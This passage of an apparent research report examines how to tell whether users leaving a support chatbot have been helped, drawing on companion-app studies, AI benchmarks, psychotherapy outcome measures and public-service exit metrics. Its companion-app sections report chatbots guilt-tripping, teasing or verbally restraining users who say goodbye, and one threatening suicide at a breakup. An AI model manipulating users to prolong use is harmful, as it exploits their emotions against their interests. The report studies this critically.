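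That check worked because the evidence of success was available. If an agent is supposed to change a booking, someone can look up the booking. In Ruth's case, the evidence is a talk with her manager and several weeks of sleep, which the transcript won't include unless she comes back and mentions them.

Some tests of emotional-support chatbots use one signal for different kinds of endings. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), a language model plays the person seeking help. Its instructions are to end the conversation with the same marker whether the person doesn't want to continue, feels that the issue has eased, or has reached a natural stopping point. The marker therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. Using a different marker for each reason would fix this in the simulation, but real users don't supply one.

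### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found that users said goodbye in fewer than a quarter of conversations, so a measure that relied on goodbyes would miss most endings. But goodbyes do let researchers see how a chatbot responds after a user says they are leaving.

The researchers tested this on six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people checked each one for emotional manipulation:

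| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. About a third of the manipulative responses suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

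Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its score shows that a companion app can let users leave, but is weaker evidence that commercial incentives explain the other scores, because Flourish differs from those apps in many ways. Chai, whose developers had openly trained for retention, had the lowest rate among the other five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some responses may reflect how those characters were written. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

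Three experiments followed, with 3,300 American adults by the paper's own count (the samples it describes add up to 3,458). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion that the researchers had built on GPT-4, then sent a goodbye. The companion gave one of six responses, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these responses and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the two:

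| Response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

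The finding that manipulation can raise use after a goodbye by up to 14 times comes from the "one more thing" teaser. The ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the teaser kept people for an extra minute and 20 seconds.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the response. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the teaser. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative responses, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending short replies to tell the chatbot off. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The second experiment, which compared only the teaser with a neutral goodbye, supports the findings on curiosity and enjoyment. The teaser raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about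 57. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. An engagement measure would still count those messages in the product's favor.

The last column of the table matters to any company that uses a guardrail, a second measure that must not get worse while the main one improves. A guardrail based on people's intention to quit would flag begging and grabbing but not the teaser, even though the teaser kept people longest and readers recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

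These were brief chats with paid strangers. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. One woman had used Replika while preparing for an exam. Afterward, she felt she no longer needed its support and decided to delete it. If she was right, this would be a graduation. The companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another woman's companion, a character with a mental illness written by another user, threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. People who volunteer for such interviews probably have more dramatic stories than most, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

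Companies can also apply the pressure outside the chat. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes an account-deletion message that reminds users of "the love that we shared".

### Benchmarks for retention-seeking behavior

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers run on many models. Several now check for behavior that encourages users to stay. Researchers send prompts to a model, and a judge, usually another model, labels the responses. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to elicit six kinds of manipulative behavior, including user retention. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts about emotional bonds with AI and sorts the responses into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries, and neutral ones. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more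 often than they maintained boundaries. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses *INTIMA*'s categories, including one for retention, with three judges instead of one.

HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation. The benchmark tested 15 models with 800 prompts under different instructions, and only four models kept their safeguards under pressure, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. Most models behaved safely by default, except in respecting users' time, Built In reports. Even without hostile instructions, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break, according to ForkLog.

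*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) provides the most detailed recent results. It tested 26 models against nine requirements, using 969 opening messages based on real messages to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten to make problems easier to elicit. One requirement prohibits "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of engagement hooks. Across all nine requirements, it failed 13.8% of its checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, failed 67.3%, so companies can change this behavior quickly.

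Verdicts on engagement hooks are unreliable. Rewording prompts slightly, without changing their meaning, changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any requirement. People had little trouble recognizing a hook, and pairs of human raters agreed on 19 of 20 responses. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human raters 82.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4 agreed with them only 57.5%. The overall ranking of models was almost the same under every judge, so a company could use such a benchmark to compare versions of its chatbot, but it should be wary of quoting one model's rate of hooks as a fact about that model.

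Most of these tests assess a single response, but pressure to stay can build up over a conversation. Huang and colleagues also ran 229 longer conversations, in which every model they could compare failed at least one check more often than it had on opening messages, partly because longer conversations contain more responses that could fail. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses a model to play a user with a written life history over several turns. In one conversation, the user wants to leave and asks for a receipt. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides it without delay or pressure, and the judge marks the conversation as safe.

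Encouraging people to seek support elsewhere is harder to score, because it can conflict with respecting their wishes. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studies people with suicidal thoughts who have refused to contact anyone else. It records whether each later response still encourages outside help, asks what stands in the way, approves of keeping the matter between the user and the chatbot, or presents the chatbot as the user's support. It separately records offers to keep talking, since almost every model makes them. A single score for respecting the user's wishes would reward a chatbot for dropping the subject of help after the first refusal.

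### Break reminders

A break reminder is a message that appears after a long stretch of use and suggests stopping for a while. OpenAI announced reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in its August 2025 statement, and some laws now require them for companion chatbots. They are easy to add and let the user decide whether to stop.

The evidence that break reminders help is thin. *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared four ways of taking a break with augmented-reality glasses in a study of 16 young adults. Nine of them ranked a plain break reminder last for long-term use. Participants called it monotonous and easy to ignore, and its countdown made some of them anxious about time. Eleven preferred an interactive story that gave them something to do during the break. The study was small and measured preferences, and no participant was in the middle of an absorbing conversation with a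 chatbot. Still, it suggests that a reminder may need to offer more than an instruction to stop.

Usage figures could also make a useless reminder look good. Suppose someone chats from ten until midnight, and a reminder persuades them to stop at eleven for 40 minutes, after which they carry on until 12:40. They have chatted for just as long and gone to bed later, but under Bing's definition, the reminder has replaced one two-hour session with two one-hour sessions. A fair test would show reminders to randomly chosen users and compare them with other users over several weeks, on both total use and an outcome people care about, such as sleep.

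A reminder also doesn't change how the chatbot behaves, so Anderson and colleagues reject relying on such features alone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, proposes a broader standard of "ease of exit". Under it, a companion would not use emotional responses to prolong a conversation needlessly or express jealousy or distress when a teenager leaves. Users would also have clear ways to delete its memories of them.

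### What a good ending leaves unknown

Huang and colleagues treat the behaviors their benchmark measures as precursors of harm, and do not claim that one bad response harms anybody. They say that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. Most of the tests above can't do that even in principle, because they use prompts from a dataset or users played by a model, which leaves no real person to follow.

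A chatbot could pass all of these tests and still fail to help Owen. When he says he is giving up on the breathing exercises, it could wish him well and mention that a doctor might help with his sleep, without pressuring him to stay or making him feel guilty. That is better than begging him to stay, but in March he may still be awake at three in the morning and never have called a doctor.

The tests could also penalize a helpful response. Suppose Ruth says goodnight the evening before she talks to her manager, and the chatbot asks whether she would like to practice her opening sentence once more. A judge might well call that an engagement hook, since it prolongs a conversation she was ending. Whether it was one depends on how the extra practice affected her talk with her manager, which happens after the transcript ends.

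## How psychotherapy decides that treatment has worked

A course of psychotherapy is meant to end, so a therapist can't judge it by whether the patient still attends. Many patients also give up partway through, so leaving doesn't show that the treatment worked. Therapy services judge success by having patients fill in the same short questionnaires several times and applying a rule about how much the scores have to change.

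### Reliable and clinically significant change

The best-known rule, set out by Jacobson and Truax in *Clinical Significance* (1991), classifies patients one at a time. A patient has recovered if their score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error and ended up on the healthy side of a cutoff. Jacobson and Truax were dissatisfied with studies that only compared the average scores of treated and untreated groups. They point out that if an obesity treatment took about two pounds off almost everyone, the usual statistics could show a large effect even though the loss was trivial.

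Scores move about even when a patient's condition doesn't, because people answer the same question a little differently on different days. Two numbers determine how much. One is *s*, the standard deviation of patients' scores before treatment, which measures how widely the scores spread. The other is *r*, the questionnaire's reliability: the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people when nothing has changed in between. A perfectly consistent questionnaire has an *r* of 1. The typical error in a single score, *E*, is

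*E* = *s* × √(1 − *r*)

A change is the difference between two scores, and both contain error, so the typical error in a change, *D*, is larger:

*D* = √(2 × *E*²)

The reliable change index, RC, divides the patient's change by that error. With *x*₁ as the score before treatment and *x*₂ as the score after it,

RC = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) ÷ *D*

If the patient hasn't really changed, RC will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The smallest change that counts as reliable is therefore 1.96 × *D*.

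Jacobson and Truax work through an imaginary questionnaire on which higher scores are better, with a standard deviation (*s*) of 7.5 and a reliability (*r*) of 0.80. The standard error of measurement (*E*) is then 3.35 and the standard error of the difference between two scores (*D*) is 4.74, so a patient has to gain at least 9.3 points for the improvement to count as reliable. With a more consistent questionnaire (*r* = 0.90), a gain of 6.6 points would be enough.

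For the cutoff, they suppose that patients average 40 before treatment (*M*₁) and that people who are functioning well average 60 (*M*₀), with the same standard deviation in both groups. The strictest cutoff is 55, two standard deviations above the patients' average. The most lenient is 45, two standard deviations below the healthy average. Halfway between the averages is 50, where a score is equally likely to come from either group. If the patients' standard deviation (*s*₁) differs from the healthy group's (*s*₀), the equivalent point is

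*c* = (*s*₀*M*₁ + *s*₁*M*₀) ÷ (*s*₀ + *s*₁)

Jacobson and Truax prefer this point when the two groups' scores overlap and good data on healthy people exist. Here is how the rule would classify three invented patients, with a cutoff of 50:

| Patient | Before | After | Change | RC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 38 | 54 | +16 | 3.37 | Recovered |
| Tom | 32 | 46 | +14 | 2.95 | Improved, not recovered |
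| Lea | 47 | 52 | +5 | 1.05 | No reliable change |

Lea crossed the cutoff, but her five-point gain could easily be measurement error. Tom gained nearly three times as much but still scores more like a patient than a healthy person. Who counts as recovered also depends on the cutoff, since Tom would qualify if it were 45 and Mina would not if it were 55.

When Jacobson and Truax applied the rule to couples who had been through marital therapy, 33% had recovered according to one questionnaire and 42% according to another, though both were supposed to measure the same thing. On the first questionnaire, 14 of the 30 couples finished so close to the cutoff that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side of it. The rule is more trustworthy for a large group than for any one couple.

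It also can't show that therapy caused a change. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. *Examining childhood experiences and personality functioning as potential predictors*, a study of patients with anxiety disorders, reports that scores on a symptom scale fell by an average of 0.28 points between the measurement before therapy and the first one during it, and by 0.59 over the whole of therapy. The two averages come from different numbers of patients, but a good part of the improvement probably came before therapy could have had much effect.

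### The test in England's health service

NHS Talking Therapies, England's free public program for anxiety and depression, applies a version of this rule to every patient who has a course of treatment. Two questionnaires do most of the work. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression and gives a score from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven about anxiety and gives a score from 0 to 21. Higher scores are worse on both. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018), which the service has since revised, gives these thresholds:

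| | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Score that makes someone a clinical case | 10 or more | 8 or more |
| Smallest reliable change | 6 points | 4 points |

Such thresholds are partly a matter of choice. *Early changes, attrition, and dose-response in low intensity psychological interventions* (2013), a study of 1,850 patients, used a threshold of 5 points on the GAD-7 rather than 4.

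The program counts a patient as recovered if they started treatment at or above the threshold on at least one questionnaire and finished below the threshold on both. A patient has reliably improved if at least one score has fallen by the reliable amount and neither has risen by it. Someone whose PHQ-9 score drops from 22 to 14 has reliably improved, but they haven't recovered because 14 is still above the threshold. A drop from 10 to 9, with a low anxiety score throughout, counts as recovery but is too small to be a reliable improvement. The program's strictest measure, reliable recovery, requires both recovery and reliable improvement.

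In March 2026, 28,245 patients recovered, but only 26,713 of them reliably, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026). The other 1,532 moved below the clinical threshold, but their scores changed too little to rule out measurement error. Counting only reliable recoveries lowers the recovery rate from 51.2% to 48.4%.

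NHS Digital (2026) reports that, for June 2026, 68.5% of people who finished a course of treatment had reliably improved, against a target of 68%. Of those who started as cases, 48.1% had reliably recovered, against a target of 50%. NHS England wants to reach 71% for improvement and 53% for recovery by 2028/29.

These rates leave out most of the people who contact the service. In June, 160,175 referrals ended, but only 58,029 of them (36%) had finished a course of treatment, which means the patient had at least two treatment sessions before the referral ended. A patient who stops coming after the third session therefore counts as having finished. The recovery rates also leave out patients who were never cases, because recovery means no longer being a case, though the rate of reliable improvement includes them.

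The recovery rate depends heavily on which referrals are included in the denominator. Dividing June's 26,698 reliable recoveries by all the referrals that ended would give a rate of about 17% instead of 48%. That would be unfair to the therapists, because many of the people referred never started treatment, needed only advice or had problems that another service handles better.

Some therapists accuse NHS England of meeting its waiting-list and recovery targets with data that include hundreds of thousands of people who dropped out without any follow-up, according to PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs*. The complaint seems stronger for the number of people treated than for the recovery rate, because patients who drop out after two or more sessions are still counted in the recovery rate and usually lower it. Leaving out those who stop after one session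 probably raises it.

### Scores from people who disappear

If a clinic collects scores only at the first appointment and at a planned last one, it has no final score for patients who stop without notice. NHS Talking Therapies instead collects scores at every session and, when a patient doesn't come back, uses the most recent score as the final one. According to NHS England's *Service standards*, this system provides outcome data on more than 98% of patients who have a course of treatment. By comparison, about 3% of the people invited to the Headspace survey completed it.

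For example, suppose 100 patients start as cases. Sixty come to a planned last session, and 36 of those have recovered. The other 40 stop coming, ten of them after their scores had already dropped into the healthy range. A clinic that had scores only from planned endings would report a recovery rate of 60%. If it used everyone's last available score, it would report 46%. If it had no final scores for the 40 who stopped coming and counted them all as failures, it would report 36%.

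NHS England warns against the first of these mistakes because people with missing final scores tend to have improved less. It counts patients without a final score as not recovered.

Suppose Ruth and Owen had each seen a therapist in such a system instead of using a chatbot, and neither was depressed. Ruth's anxiety scores over three sessions were 12, 9 and 5, and Owen's over four were 12, 13, 12 and 11. Both then stopped coming without explanation. The system would count Ruth as reliably recovered and Owen as unchanged. The scores don't show why either of them left or what happened after their last visit. Owen could have recovered or become much worse since.

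### Why people who come less often may do just as well

Therapy researchers have also studied for decades whether more treatment brings more benefit. According to *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*, Howard and colleagues proposed in 1986 that one session be treated as one dose, like a unit of medicine. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* reports their estimate that about 50% of patients had measurably improved by session 8 and about 75% by session 26. On this dose-response account, benefit rises with the number of sessions and then levels off. The first eight sessions added an average of about six percentage points each, and the next 18 added less than one and a half each.

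Critics replied that ordinary clinics do much worse. Hansen, Lambert and Forman found that only 20% of patients in routine care improved, after an average of five sessions, and argued that it would take well over 20 sessions for more than half to make a clinically significant gain. The Canadian guideline for treating depression, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, suggests 12 to 16 sessions for most patients but says the link between sessions attended and improvement "remains unclear".

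One reason it is unclear is that patients help to decide how many sessions they have. According to the good-enough-level account, people stop when they have improved enough for their own purposes, and some reach that point much sooner than others. Suppose three patients start with the same score, and each stops after improving by eight points:

| Patient | Improvement per session | Sessions attended | Total improvement | Total if the clinic allows only 12 sessions |
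|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 points | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Medium | 1 point | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | 0.5 points | 16 | 8 | 6 |

Every session helped all three patients. But a researcher who plotted total improvement against sessions attended would find a flat line, and might conclude that the extra sessions hadn't helped. If treatment were limited to 12 sessions, the line would slope downward, because the patient who attended the most sessions would have improved least.

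The same patients would also produce a curve like Howard's. A third of them have improved enough by session 4, two thirds by session 8, and the last one only at session 16. The curve flattens because the slow patients are the ones still in treatment, even though the value of a session hasn't fallen for any of them. (Steady improvement is a simplification. Fewer than 20% of patients improve in a straight line, according to Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Usage Time*.)

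Clinical records fit parts of both accounts. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, the typical patient who attended two sessions improved by 3 points on the PHQ-9. Improvement rose by about a point with each further session, up to seven, and then leveled off. This looks like a dose-response curve, but the low figures at the start may partly reflect failed treatment, because short courses include many people who broke off therapy, 31.5% of whom came only twice. Among patients who completed therapy, 47.1% did so before the eighth session, which suggests that many people need fewer than the 12 to 16 sessions in the guideline.

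Different treatments also seem to work at different speeds. *The effectiveness of high-intensity CBT and counselling alone and following low-intensity CBT*, a reanalysis of a British audit, found that patients who had counseling attended fewer sessions than those who had cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The two groups' outcomes did not differ significantly after adjusting for how ill patients were at the start and how many sessions they attended.

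Meyer and colleagues extend the good-enough argument to therapy delivered by software. They describe an analysis in which people who used a program heavily at first, but whose use then fell quickly, improved more than groups with higher total use. In their view, the software teaches skills that people then practice elsewhere, so people need it less once they have learned them. Three of the four authors work for GAIA, the company behind deprexis, an online program for depression, and some of their evidence comes from that program. A company would need scores from the people who left to show that its product fits the argument, as with Christensen and Mackinnon's "e-attainers".

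### Dropping out

Estimates of how many patients drop out of therapy vary widely, partly because researchers define dropping out in different ways. Some count anyone who attends fewer than a set number of sessions. Others count people who stop before they have recovered, or who stop without the therapist's agreement. If Ruth had planned eight sessions and quit after three because she was sleeping again, she would be a dropout under the definitions based on session count and therapist agreement, but not under the one based on recovery.

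*Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* gives average dropout rates of roughly 19% to 46% for psychotherapy in general and 15% to 26% for CBT. An unpublished analysis found a rate of 31% in the English program. These rates count patients whose departure someone classed as premature.

The evidence on whether people who leave therapy early have improved is mixed. *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs* found that symptoms improved both in patients whose therapy ended as planned and in those whose therapy ended early. *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree to End Treatment* reports that measured improvement was associated with agreed endings. Together with NHS England's observation about missing scores, these findings suggest that people who leave unannounced have often improved somewhat, but less on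 average than those who stay to the end. They have usually had less treatment too. In the study of therapist effects, people who broke off had a median of four sessions, compared with eight for those who finished.

An average like that includes patients like Ruth and patients like Owen, and therapists can't reliably tell them apart by impression. Even during treatment, therapists often find it hard to detect how a patient is responding. Kullgard, Holmqvist and Andersson (2022), in *Premature Dropout From Psychotherapy*, surveyed 116 Swedish therapists about why their patients had left, but such explanations are secondhand and may not be neutral. In a later study, *The one that got away*, therapists described feeling guilt, inadequacy or relief when a patient disappeared.

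### Whether recovery lasts

Patients can relapse even when they and their therapist agreed to end treatment. NHS recovery rates reflect patients' condition at their last session, so someone who has recovered by their last session in June and relapses in August still counts as a recovery. NHS England tells services not to discharge patients as soon as they reach the threshold, even though doing so would look efficient. Patients should first have learned enough to stay well and have a plan for preventing relapse. The manual also recommends a review or discharge within two or three months of the end of a course, to check that the improvement has lasted.

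Stopping at the threshold can also be too soon if the questionnaire missed the main problem. The manual describes a trial of treatment for social anxiety in which most patients had recovered on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 by the middle of therapy. Their disability and their scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell markedly only after the full course. A therapist who relied on the general questionnaires would have been tempted to discharge them halfway through and risk a relapse.

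*Patient outcomes and session dose in a randomized controlled trial* tested standard and adapted versions of a treatment for sleep problems. The median number of sessions for a meaningful improvement in sleep disturbance was eight in the standard version and six in the adapted one. Six months later the figures were seven and six, so the improvement didn't seem to depend on continuing treatment. Meyer and colleagues report that early improvement among deprexis users was linked to benefits up to three years later. These results don't show that stopping early is safe for everyone, because people who improve quickly may have had milder or more temporary problems to begin with.

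Measuring relapse requires the same two tests as measuring recovery, in reverse. A patient who finishes treatment with a PHQ-9 score of 9 and scores 10 a month later counts as a case again, but a one-point rise is well within the questionnaire's error. Also requiring a rise of at least six points would avoid counting this as a relapse.

### What a chatbot could borrow

Repeated scores are the easiest part to copy. A support chatbot's developers could ask Ruth the GAD-7 questions when she starts and again every two weeks, the period the questions cover. If she stopped using it, they would have a recent score. But they would have only a starting score for someone who opened the app once, and a chatbot may have a great many users like that. Leaving them out, as the NHS does with patients who come once, would be defensible only if the developers also published how many there were.

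The questions should probably not come from the chatbot, which could learn to coax people into giving good scores. NHS England has a similar concern about the separate forms on which patients rate their care, and says patients should never fill them in with the therapist present.

The NHS also has a therapist and patient agree on a main problem and on goals before treatment starts. A chatbot could ask Ruth what would have to change for her to stop needing it. She might answer that she wants to have the talk with her manager and sleep through most nights. Goals like these would be more useful than an anxiety score for many chatbot users, who may not be ill enough for the score to show an improvement. Someone who starts at 3 on the GAD-7 can't drop by the required four points, however much the conversations help. The NHS's *Talking therapies* (2025) explains that patients don't need a diagnosis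 for the English program either. But a trained clinician assesses them, and in March 2026 only about 4% of those who finished a course had started below the threshold for a case.

A planned ending is harder to apply to chatbots because they have no fixed course. Patients in the English program had an average of 8.4 sessions in 2024–25, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25*. The manual advises therapists to offer an initial number of sessions and then review progress. Ruth can open her chatbot at any hour for as long as she likes. The developers could still offer her a review after six weeks, a choice between stopping and continuing, and a short follow-up two or three months later.

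They would lack somebody to question the scores. The NHS manual gives the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress who reports fewer intrusive memories. The therapist has to find out whether the patient is recovering or just avoiding reminders of the trauma. Ruth might likewise feel calmer because she has decided never to raise the dispute with her manager, and her anxiety score would fall just as it would if she had settled it.

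## What social services learned from counting exits

England's therapy program judges a departure by the patient's last symptom scores. Other public services use administrative records, such as a closed welfare case or a move into an apartment, and governments have often tied money to those records. These services' experience is the closest thing to a test of what might happen if a company rewarded its product teams for graduations.

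### Welfare caseloads

The United States gives cash to poor families with children through Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which Congress created in 1996 and the states run. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Work Requirements* (2026), a state risks losing part of its federal grant unless half of the families it assists are working or preparing for work. That required share drops by one percentage point for each percent the state's caseload has fallen since a base year. For example, a state whose caseload has fallen by 40%, from 50,000 families to 30,000, needs only 10% of its families to be working or preparing for work.

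The state earns the credit whether or not the families who left have jobs, as Congress intended. In a report, a House committee called reducing welfare dependency a "true outcome" and "a goal in which no one can argue", whereas it regarded counting who takes part in work programs as measuring a process.

Here is how the rule worked for three states in fiscal year 2023:

| State | Credit (percentage points) | Share of families required | Share engaged in work |
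|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 50.0 | 0% | 2.6% |
| California | 38.6 | 11.4% | 46.7% |
| Maine | 0 | 50% | 75.7% |

All three met the standard, as did every other state. The requirement was zero in 41 jurisdictions.

States could also raise the share of recipients engaged in work without helping anyone find a job. California began paying $10 to working parents who were already getting food assistance, which made them TANF recipients with jobs. Some payments elsewhere were as low as $1. A 2023 law stopped states from counting families who got less than $35 a month.

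In *TANF and Work* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families, which oversees TANF, says it is right to reward states for moving families from welfare to work, and attributes the credit's problems to loopholes such as extra credit for spending that states were already doing. It also reports that only seven states would have met the 50% target in 2024 without the credit. Congress has since moved the base year from 2005 to 2015, but the agency estimates that 37 states still had a target of zero in 2026. The agency's defense holds only if the families who leave welfare go to work, which the credit doesn't require.

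The number of families on cash assistance fell from 5.1 million in 1994 to about 1 million in 2024. Most of the decline did not come from a fall in need. The Congressional Research Service estimates that 79% of eligible people received assistance in 1994, and 27% in 2017.

ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, combined early studies of families who left welfare in several areas and found that about three in five leavers were working at any given time. Those with jobs earned about $3,000 a quarter, and leavers' family incomes were near the poverty line. Later studies found similar results, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Most Parents Leaving TANF Work, But in Low-Paying, Unstable Jobs*. Few leavers worked steadily through their first year. Parents who had lost benefits through penalties or time limits were less likely to work than other leavers,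 but when success is measured by caseload, their exits count the same as those of parents who found jobs.

Maryland's records cover a longer period. The University of Maryland School of Social Work found that people who left welfare earned about $9,000 in their first year after leaving and about $21,000 in their fifteenth, just above the poverty threshold for a family of three. Nearly half returned to welfare at some point, most within five years.

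None of these studies shows what would have happened to the same families if they had stayed on assistance. Experiments that began in the 1980s give better evidence, because they compared parents who had to take part in a work program with similar parents who did not. Required participation raised employment and reduced the use of welfare, so the optimists were partly right. But average incomes didn't change, because families lost about as much in benefits as they gained in pay. Incomes did rise in a set of experiments that let working parents keep more of their benefits. That policy can also keep families on assistance for longer, so a state that adopted it would tend to do worse on the caseload measure even though its families had higher incomes.

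Congress has authorized pilots in five states, starting in fiscal year 2026, that measure the program by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more.

### Drug treatment in England

England's main measure of drug treatment also checks whether people return after leaving. Public Health England's *Evidence review of the outcomes that can be expected of drug misuse* defines a success as someone who leaves treatment free of dependence, no longer takes a prescribed substitute such as methadone, and does not come back for more treatment within six months.

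The check for people returning to treatment within six months is meant to guard against poor or unethical practice, such as discharging people who aren't ready. People who had been through treatment overwhelmingly told Public Health England that six months was too short to demonstrate a stable recovery, and the agency recommended also reporting returns within 12 months. A longer check delays the results. The national monitoring system's figures for March 2026, in NDTMS's *Public Health Outcomes Framework C19 (formerly 2.15) reports*, cover people who finished treatment by September 2025. With a 12-month check, they would cover only people who finished by March 2025.

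In those figures, 7,546 of the 136,819 people treated for opiate use (5.5%) completed treatment and did not return. The rate was 29.0% for other drugs and 34.8% for alcohol. The Nuffield Trust's *Adult substance misuse services* gives a completion rate of 23% for opiates in 2024/25, about four times as high. That rate covers only people who left treatment, and it counts completions even if the person later came back. Most people treated for opiates don't leave in a given year, so excluding them raises the rate substantially.

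From 2012 to 2014, eight English areas paid drug services partly or wholly by results, and completing treatment without returning carried some of the largest payments. Jones, Pierce and colleagues, in *Does paying service providers by results improve recovery outcomes for drug misusers*, compared these areas with the rest of England over the two years before and after the change:

| | Pilot areas, before | Pilot areas, after | Other areas, before | Other areas, after |
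|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment within 12 months | 34% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| Completed within six months and stayed away for 12 | 20% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Stayed away for 12 months, among those who completed within six | 82% | 90% | 85% | 86% |

The pilot areas seem to have done well in the last row and badly in the row above it because the two rows count different people. The services had fewer returns to report after the change because they had declared far fewer people finished. Out of every 1,000 people who started treatment in the pilot areas before the change, about 240 completed it within six months, and about 43 of those came back. Afterward, about 156 completed it, and only 16 of those came back.

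Jones and colleagues suggest that staff may have delayed recording a completion until relapse seemed less likely. That would protect the payment for patients staying out of treatment, and it might help patients if they got more treatment in the meantime. Among people still in treatment, the share who reported no use of illicit drugs or alcohol rose from 22% to 27% in the pilot areas and barely changed elsewhere. But unplanned departures also rose, from 39% to 47%, and extra care is hard to see as the reason. The pilot areas had volunteered for the scheme, so other differences between them and the rest of England may account for some of these changes.

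Despite critics' expectations, services don't seem to have picked easier clients, since the share of clients who used opiates rose in the pilot areas and fell elsewhere. The scheme based payments on how complex each client's problems were at the first assessment, which may have removed the incentive to pick easier clients.

A check for returns to treatment misses anyone who relapses and doesn't ask for help. Jones and colleagues note that staying away may reflect resistance to treatment rather than a lack of need. For the pilots, the Department of Health considered also requiring a person to stay out of the criminal justice system for 12 months. That would catch some people who relapse and are arrested before they return to a clinic.

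A count of exits would not show how many people died after leaving. For *Impact of treatment for opioid dependence on fatal drug‐related poisoning*, Pierce, Bird and colleagues (2015) linked the treatment records of 151,983 people in England to death records. In the first 28 days after leaving treatment with methadone or a similar medicine, people died of drug poisoning at a rate of 9.3 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 2.7 during treatment after the first month. After adjusting for age, injecting and other differences, the risk was about 3.6 times as high. People lose their tolerance for opioids when they stop taking them, so a relapse becomes more dangerous.

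The study found no clear difference in this risk between people recorded as completing treatment and people who had dropped out. Under the official definition as written, someone who completes treatment, relapses and dies within a month has left successfully and not returned.

The British government has since changed its headline measure. The *National Combating Drugs Outcomes Framework* (2023) counts both people who complete treatment and people still in treatment who have stopped or greatly reduced their drug use. This removes the pressure to discharge someone who is doing well on methadone. The government acknowledges that the new measure doesn't show whether the gains last after treatment ends, which the old one was at least meant to show.

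### Homelessness services

American homelessness services also report where people go when they leave. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has each local network of services report how many people leave for permanent housing, and how many of those return to homelessness within 6, 12 and 24 months. The calculation starts with people who moved into permanent housing two years earlier, according to *System Performance Measures*, a help page from Bitfocus, which makes software for these services. Another Bitfocus guide, *HUDX-223-AD System Performance Measures*, explains that the results count in the annual competition for federal funds.

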